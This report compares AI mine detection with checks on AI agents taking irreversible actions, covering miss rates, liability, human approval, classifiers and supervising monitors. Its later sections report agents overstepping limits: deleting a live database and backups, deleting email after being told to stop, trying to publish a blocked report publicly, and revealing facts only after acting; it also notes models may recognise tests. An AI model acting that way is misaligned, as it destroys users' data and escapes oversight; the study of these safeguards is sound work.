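A detector that misses many contaminated areas can still provide strong evidence that an area is contaminated, but it cannot rule contamination out. Suppose 10% of the areas in a district are contaminated, and software flags 60% of those and 2% of the clean ones. If it flags an area, the chance of contamination rises from 10% to 77%. If it does not, the chance falls only to 4.3%. To bring that down to 0.1%, the software would have to flag 99.1% of contaminated areas.

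Positive findings need some proof too. According to *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)*, survey teams have historically exaggerated the size of contaminated areas, and an authority may want to question a large hazardous area based on a single visible mine. A false alarm that enters the database can keep a family off its land for years and send a clearance team to an empty field. Someone should therefore confirm what the image shows and look for more evidence before drawing the boundary.

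### Four uses, ordered by what a miss would cause

| Use of the detector | Effect of a miss | Who might still find the mine |
|---|---|---|
| Adding evidence that an area is contaminated | The area keeps its current status | A survey team, using other evidence |
| Directing survey teams | The team arrives later | The same team, if the money lasts |
| Shrinking the area to be cleared | The mine is left outside the boundary | Probably whoever uses the land |
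| Declaring land safe after a search | The mine is left in land that people had avoided | Probably whoever uses the land |

The first two uses are fairly safe as long as nobody treats the lack of an alarm as evidence that the ground is clear. The third is much more consequential, because shrinking a hazardous area means releasing the land outside the new boundary. UNMAS asks for the same confidence in reduced land as in cleared land.

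Shrinking a suspected area can still be easier to justify than declaring all of it safe, because the edges are often less likely to be contaminated. For example, consider a search that would detect contamination 90% of the time, with no false alarms, and finds nothing. If the chance of contamination was 1% before the search, as it might be at a doubtful edge, it is about 0.1% afterwards. If it was 50%, as it might be near a former trench, it is still about 9%. An authority could therefore reasonably accept a detector for only part of a field.

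A team can also slip from one use into another without noticing. Say a drone detector finds some mines in a long row, and a planner draws the boundary around the finds. The detector was supposed to add evidence, but now its misses determine where clearance stops. If it finds each mine independently with a probability of p, the chance that at least k mines lie beyond the last find at one end is

(1 − p)ᵏ.

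This detector's recall is 24%, so the lowest-risk way to use it would be to clear well past the last find at each end. To be 95% sure of including every mine, the planner would have to allow for ten more at each end, or 50 metres if the mines were 5 metres apart. With a recall of 90%, one more mine, or 5 metres, would be enough. Misses tend to cluster, for example where the grass is thick, so the real margins should be wider.

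### Who is liable for a missed mine

The 2019 edition of the land release standard makes the state responsible for explosive ordnance on its territory, and liable for victims even on land it has accepted as released. An operator is in principle not liable for a missed item if an investigation shows it followed the agreed process. The operator is liable if it lacked accreditation, deliberately broke national rules, made gross procedural errors or was grossly negligent.

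These principles protect operators who make sensible decisions. If every missed mine led to a lawsuit, operators would have a strong incentive to clear land that almost certainly contains nothing. But the arrangement works only if the approved process is good.

Applied to AI, the principles put most of the burden on the authority. If it approves a detector for reducing land and the operator uses it as approved, the state is responsible for a missed mine. An operator that used the same software without approval could be liable itself. An authority that can't reliably test a detector therefore has a good reason to refuse approval, even if the detector might save lives by speeding up the work.

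The principles do not assign liability to the developer, who usually knows most about the software's weaknesses. An authority could partly address this in contracts, for instance by requiring developers to disclose known failures and report every update.

### Gasser's objection and the reply

In the editorial *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, Gasser (2024) opposes using AI for safety-related tasks, such as detecting individual mines, until extensive research shows that it is reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". Gasser, a consultant who investigated failed demining technologies in the late 1990s, is enthusiastic about other uses of AI, including translation, reporting and teaching people about the danger of mines, but warns that careless use in detection could discredit these other uses too.

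By 1998, research on new ways to clear mines had cost nearly $1 billion without producing breakthroughs to match. Promoters were already offering airborne sensors, thermal imaging and data fusion more than 20 years ago, but Gasser puts the uptake at "near zero". This record justifies scepticism about new claims, but it counts less against drone cameras, which Rabie and Basto describe as now widely used in demining, mainly because they have become so cheap.

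Gasser also objects that if an AI system makes a serious error, there will be no audit trail and no sure way to prevent it from happening again. This is only partly right. *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* lists the records that should support a land release, including equipment tests, training records and logs of key decisions. A drone team could add every image, the software version, the threshold and all the scores. If a farmer later found a mine, an investigator could check whether the mine had been visible in the images and how the software had scored it. Most deminers could not reconstruct that much from the tones of a hand-held detector.

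The investigator could not easily learn why a neural network gave a visible mine a low score. The developer could retrain the network with that image, but nobody would know whether it would detect the next mine in similar grass. Gasser's second point therefore still holds. Developers also often keep their training data secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to anticipate such failures.

Kischelewski and colleagues reply that Gasser's concerns about generative AI, such as chatbots that give plausible but false answers, have little relevance to detection. They expect traditional machine learning to keep the main role, and note that the simpler methods are easier to explain. They also see AI as a tool for experts, "thereby limiting the risks and responsibilities of the system", and think fully automated clearance is a long way off.

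They are right that a radar classifier does not make things up the way a chatbot does, but generative models have entered the field indirectly, through the artificial training images described earlier. Most of Gasser's case also applies to ordinary classifiers, which can miss a mine, fail on unfamiliar terrain or come from a developer who keeps the training data secret. Explainable methods would help, but the 100 studies that Kischelewski and colleagues reviewed most often used neural networks, which are hard to explain.

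Kischelewski and colleagues appeal to human experts but leave open the most important question, which is whether the expert examines more than the alarms. The risk in any human review depends on this. They also do not settle who is responsible if an expert trusts the software and a mine remains. As evidence of high performance, they cite image detectors that find up to 90% of targets. That could be excellent for directing a survey, but it would leave at least one target in ten undetected if nobody searched again.

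Gasser's position also has problems. "Beyond reasonable doubt" does not specify a detection rate, so a developer cannot know when a system has passed. Gasser also wants AI to meet the same safety criteria as manual clearance, and says people already perform some of the tasks to a very high standard. But in the trial cited earlier, experienced deminers found only 90% of the mines even in easy conditions. A fair test would have deminers and the AI system search the same ground.

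A general ban on AI for detecting individual mines would also rule out its safest use. If software finds only a quarter of the visible mines but most of its alarms are real, a survey team is still better off with those alarms. Gasser's strict standard makes much more sense for shrinking hazardous areas or declaring land safe. Both sides already agree that realistic trials with standardised data would help settle the matter.

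### How dogs and contractors earn approval

Authorities license dogs to detect explosives even though nobody can inspect how a dog recognises them. They usually test a dog and its handler together on ground where targets are buried in positions the handler does not know, and they repeat the test periodically. The people also need qualifications, and *IMAS* (2023), an overview of new and revised standards, includes a test protocol for the competencies of animal handlers, team leaders and instructors.

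An authority could judge a neural network by its results, as it does with dogs, so being hard to explain is not in itself a reason to refuse one. But a dog's licence does not show that its miss rate is very low, because licensing tests rarely contain the hundreds of targets needed to show that. Authorities also rely on long field experience with dogs, which they do not yet have with AI detectors.

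Software has one advantage over dogs, because every copy of a version behaves in the same way and a developer can test that version on many sites. The main danger is that every copy also has the same faults. A tired or badly trained dog affects only the land it searched, but if a detector cannot recognise a certain mine, every team that uses it will miss that mine, possibly in several countries. An update in effect creates a new detector, so the authority may not be able to rely on earlier test results.

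The US Defense Department accredits the companies that classify buried metal at its former ranges. A company must pass an audit of its quality system and demonstrate at a test site that it can tell munitions from scrap. Accreditation therefore covers the company's people, instruments and procedures together. Project teams still use blind seeds and validation digs at each site.

The American approach suits AI better than approving an algorithm alone. A drone detector's miss rate depends on the camera, the flying height, the season, the threshold and the reviewer. An authority could license the whole combination for specified mines and ground, and require a new test when an operator changes any part that matters. But a small operator in a poor country could not afford the American approach without outside help.

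### What operators in Ukraine use AI for

Most reported uses in Ukraine fall under the first two rows of the table, adding evidence and directing teams. Ukraine based part of its 2026 demining plan on GRIT, an automated tool that helps decide which land to deal with first. It combines layers of data to estimate benefits such as restored farming and access to services. An error could send teams to the wrong place first, but the tool is not used to declare any land safe.

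The AI-assisted surveys by Norwegian People's Aid belong here too. Based on the figures given earlier, they confirmed about 21 times as many hazardous areas per site as the organization's other surveys. Better image analysis alone cannot explain so large a difference. Still, the figures come from real operations and show that the method can be used in survey work.

James Cowan, chief executive of the HALO Trust, made a broader case for technology at the UNMAS conference. He said HALO's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months, and argued that fewer, more skilled people could achieve more with new survey tools, detectors and semi-autonomous machines. He also called the new land release standard "at its heart a permission structure", including permission to cancel land that does not need clearing.

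Cowan has a point, since most land is already released through survey, and when a team clears a hectare unnecessarily, another has to wait. But UNMAS's summary of the speech contains no detection rates. Falling budgets also create pressure to use AI to reduce the area marked as hazardous before anyone has shown that it misses few enough mines. At the same conference, the World Food Programme asked whether mine action was too slow, too safe or too expensive.

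The UNDP trials described earlier went further than survey, because a robot removed the ordnance that a drone had found, but they did so only at a prepared site. GICHD's *MASG Meeting* (2025), an update for donors, calls field tests of drone sensors and robots promising, but lists buried items and clutter among the problems that need more work.

Companies that sell detectors tend to publish more impressive figures, such as NEC's "match rate" of over 90% and Gamma Reality's report of no false positives, but neither is a miss rate. An authority could ask every vendor how many mines were in the test, how many the detector missed, what the conditions were, and whether the developer had seen the site before. Subsphere, a company that ran a session at the UNMAS conference, warned that AI marketing was hiding serious technical limitations.

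AI can also help after land has been released. The UN's project services agency, UNOPS, used AI and satellite or aerial imagery to track changes in a demined part of Kandahar, Afghanistan, over 13 years, and counted about 4,000 new houses and nine schools. An authority could use the same method to spot construction on land that a team had searched only to the depth needed for grazing, and send someone to check the land before builders dig below that depth.

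## What demining practice suggests for AI agents that take irreversible actions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools such as email, file storage and payment systems. It often decides and acts in one step, whereas a mine detector only reports what it detects and somebody else decides what to do. Some of an agent's actions cannot be undone, so its developers, like deminers, must decide how much certainty to require before a check lets something pass.

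### When an agent's action is irreversible

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how fully someone can reverse them. Exact reversal requires three things:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists. Deleting the only copy of a file breaks this condition.
- Whoever acted can restore that state without anyone else's help. A payment usually breaks it, because the recipient has to send the money back.
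- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it. Publishing private information breaks it, and a backup is no use because people have already read the information.

Whether a command can be undone depends on the system it runs on. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages. The professor got them back only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude could not reach them.

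PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had no such protection. Its founder, Jer Crane, described how it lost its data in April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A coding agent called Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single command to its cloud provider, Railway. The agent later listed the safety rules it had broken. According to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), Railway's chief executive helped restore data. But PocketOS could not have restored it alone, which makes the deletion irreversible by Waghmare and Sufi's definition.

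Irreversible actions are a small share of what AI agents do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 randomly chosen tool calls and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible, although Claude made that judgement from limited context.

For an agent, a miss is a harmful action that a check passes as safe. A false alarm is a needless interruption, either a question to the user or a block on legitimate work. The c/L rule for setting thresholds also applies here, with c as the burden of an interruption.

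### Whether agents notice and ask

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios, many of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the first scenario involves moving an image to the Trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, and the second involves deleting it permanently. All ten models chose to act less often when the action was irreversible, and the share of trials in which they acted fell by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. However, only 12 pairs tested irreversibility, and some of those also changed other things.

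Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it only judged a proposed action. Pochampally tested this by turning 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a developer who only asks a model what it would do will probably overestimate its caution. Models did much better when a written policy settled the answer, and the three tested were right 97% to 100% of the time.

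Agents also fail to connect facts they have already seen. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) presents 600 office tasks that each end in one irreversible confirmation. In one, an agent books a spa session for a client. One screen gives the hot tub's temperature as 40°C, and another shows that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Open-weight and other general-purpose models confirmed the harmful action in 71% to 92% of runs without extended reasoning and in 18% to 52% with it. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to 1% to 22%.

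The agents had opened the decisive page in at least 99.3% of runs, so these misses are more like an operator ignoring a detector's tone than a detector getting no signal. Claude and GPT models confirmed the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, but three of the five configurations finished only 24% to 66% of the harmless versions of the tasks.

Some agents mention a problem too late. In one set-up in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B sometimes made an irreversible cancellation even though a second record matched the request. In 63% of those runs, it told the user about the second match only after cancelling.

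### Whether people read approval requests

The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask a person for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of this safeguard. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, a coding agent, and once in each session replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A separate classifier, a model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands.

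The testers would have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 commands, and they caught six of those, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16.

Anthropic sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. Also, the 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test of deliberately ambiguous cases in which the classifier missed 81%.

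People make better approval decisions when the request includes more information. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions using four kinds of approval request. Half the proposed actions broke a restriction the user had set, for example by sending an auditor raw invoices instead of totals.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
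|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last improvement is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from a 20-point drop in harmful approvals to a 4-point rise. All four detection rates are probably higher than they would be in real work, where harmful requests are rare and people want more evidence before objecting, as mammogram readers do.

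Even people who read a request may approve an action they should refuse. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised 18 simulated actions, seven of which went beyond the task. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of those seven, and 35% of them allowed the permanent deletion of an old timesheet. Another group first wrote standing rules, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

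Many users stop reviewing what agents do altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, mostly because the user had switched on automatic approval.

### Four demining practices applied to agents

| Demining practice | Version for an agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dig up inconclusive objects | Block, or ask about, any action that the check cannot classify | Tested in simulations |
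| Plant blind seeds | Insert a harmless copy of a dangerous request | Tested in staged sessions; an analogy for live work |
| Dig up a sample of rejected objects | Re-examine a random sample of approved actions | Mostly analogy |
| Leave the release decision to the authority | Let something other than the agent approve irreversible actions | Tested for separate software; an analogy for an independent body |

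**Treating unclear actions as dangerous.** Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that tracks where the data in each file came from and labels each action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and labelled six unknown. Blocking the unknown actions as well cuts the miss rate from 10.8% to 5.8%, but it also stopped two of 120 harmless actions, in addition to five false alarms. It disrupted harmless work much more when part of the record was missing, and agents then completed only 77% of harmless tasks.

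As with mine detection, having a person review low-confidence answers does not catch confident mistakes. Yan tested software that sorts tools by their consequences and found that it would let through 14% of the tools in a forbidden category. Most of these misses were made with high confidence, so sending low-confidence answers to the user reduced the rate only to 11%, while needless interruptions rose from 4% to 7%.

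**Planting known test cases.** Anthropic's experiment was in effect a blind-seeding trial for reviewers. Such a trial is easier to run safely with software than in a minefield, because Anthropic changed only the text on the screen and approving it ran nothing dangerous. A company could do the same during ordinary work to measure each reviewer's miss rate. Seeding sometimes makes X-ray screeners more alert, but the idea that it would do the same for these reviewers rests only on analogy.

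Planting tests for the agent is harder, because a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual, much as a deminer might spot freshly cut turf over a test item. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. This warning should be read alongside the card's findings on whether the model can tell it is being evaluated.

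**Auditing approved actions.** Agents leave logs, so checking an approved action takes far less work than digging a hole. If an auditor examined 8,000 irreversible actions, about as many as Anthropic's sample of tool calls contained, and found none harmful, the auditor could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions was below about 1 in 2,700.

In the closest study, Anthropic had a model regrade sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, rather than a random sample. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This audit could not find harm in sessions that nothing had flagged. The grader may also miss the same harm as the classifier, just as an inspector with the same detector may miss the same mine.

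An audit done after an irreversible action cannot undo it, but it can show that the check needs a stricter threshold. If the system held emails or payments for an hour before sending them, an auditor could stop them in that time, and the audit would work more like a second search.

**Separating the decision from the agent.** *Never the Number* (2026) states the principle that a component that can make things up may influence which action is proposed, but never which action is executed. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested a version of this principle in a simulated online shop. A second model, the supervisor, saw every irreversible action, such as a refund or a cancellation, before it happened and could replace one action per run. Five supervisors each watched 62 runs heading for failure and 25 heading for success. They intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and in one to eight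 of the successful ones.

The supervisors' interventions raised the success rate of the failing runs by 31 to 46 percentage points, compared with letting the agent repeat its own action. The supervisors were thus much better at noticing trouble than at fixing it. For irreversible actions, noticing is often enough, because the system can hold the action and call a person.

This separation is still weaker than in demining, where a state body accepts the land and carries much of the liability. Anthropic makes both Claude and the classifier that checks it. None of these experiments tests whether an outside authority would make better decisions.

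### Where the comparison breaks down

A mine stays the same whether or not a detector finds it, but an agent that is blocked often tries another way. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, until the classifier stopped it. Each new attempt is another one the check could miss. If a check misses 11% of dangerous attempts, independently, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 30%. That estimate is pessimistic, because the agent's next attempt is often safer. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, but that leaves the decision to the reviewers who caught 13.6%.

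An authority can list the mines in a district and license a detector for those types. Harmful actions can't be listed this way, because the same click to book a hot tub can be safe for one client and dangerous for another. Even irreversibility is hard to catalogue. Waghmare and Sufi drafted irreversibility classes for 536 tools, but when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft, and 67 were higher. A miss rate measured on one set of harmful actions is therefore weak evidence of the miss rate on other kinds.

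Agents also act far more often than deminers dig. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 0.8% of them irreversible, and one in 1,000 of those is harmful. A check that misses 11% of harmful actions would let through roughly one a day. If it also raised false alarms on 0.4% of the actions it examined, checking every action would cause 4,000 interruptions a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would cause 32. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system that limits its checks in a similar way. Its developers mark each type of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The "always" actions go to the user, the "never" actions run automatically, and a model judges the "maybe" actions.

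A deminer can put the detector down at any moment without changing the ground, whereas stopping an AI agent midway through a task may leave an order cancelled and the customer without a refund. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early irreversible step can limit every later correction. This claim rests on reasoning, and the experiments above do not measure how often stopping does harm.

Attempts to stop an agent may also fail. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, whose agent began deleting her email in February 2026 although she had told it only to suggest deletions. It kept going after she messaged it to stop, and she had to run to the computer. At PocketOS, nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. A check before an agent's first irreversible action is safer than a plan to interrupt it.

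Unlike an explosion, an AI agent's deletion can be reversed if the company keeps backups where the agent cannot delete them. Backups reduce the loss from a miss, but not the number of misses. Waghmare and Sufi tested this approach on small text files. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original but erased edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions kept those edits when they were in a different paragraph and left overlapping ones for a person to resolve. A well-placed backup may therefore do more good than a better check for deletions, but it cannot undo the publication of a secret.
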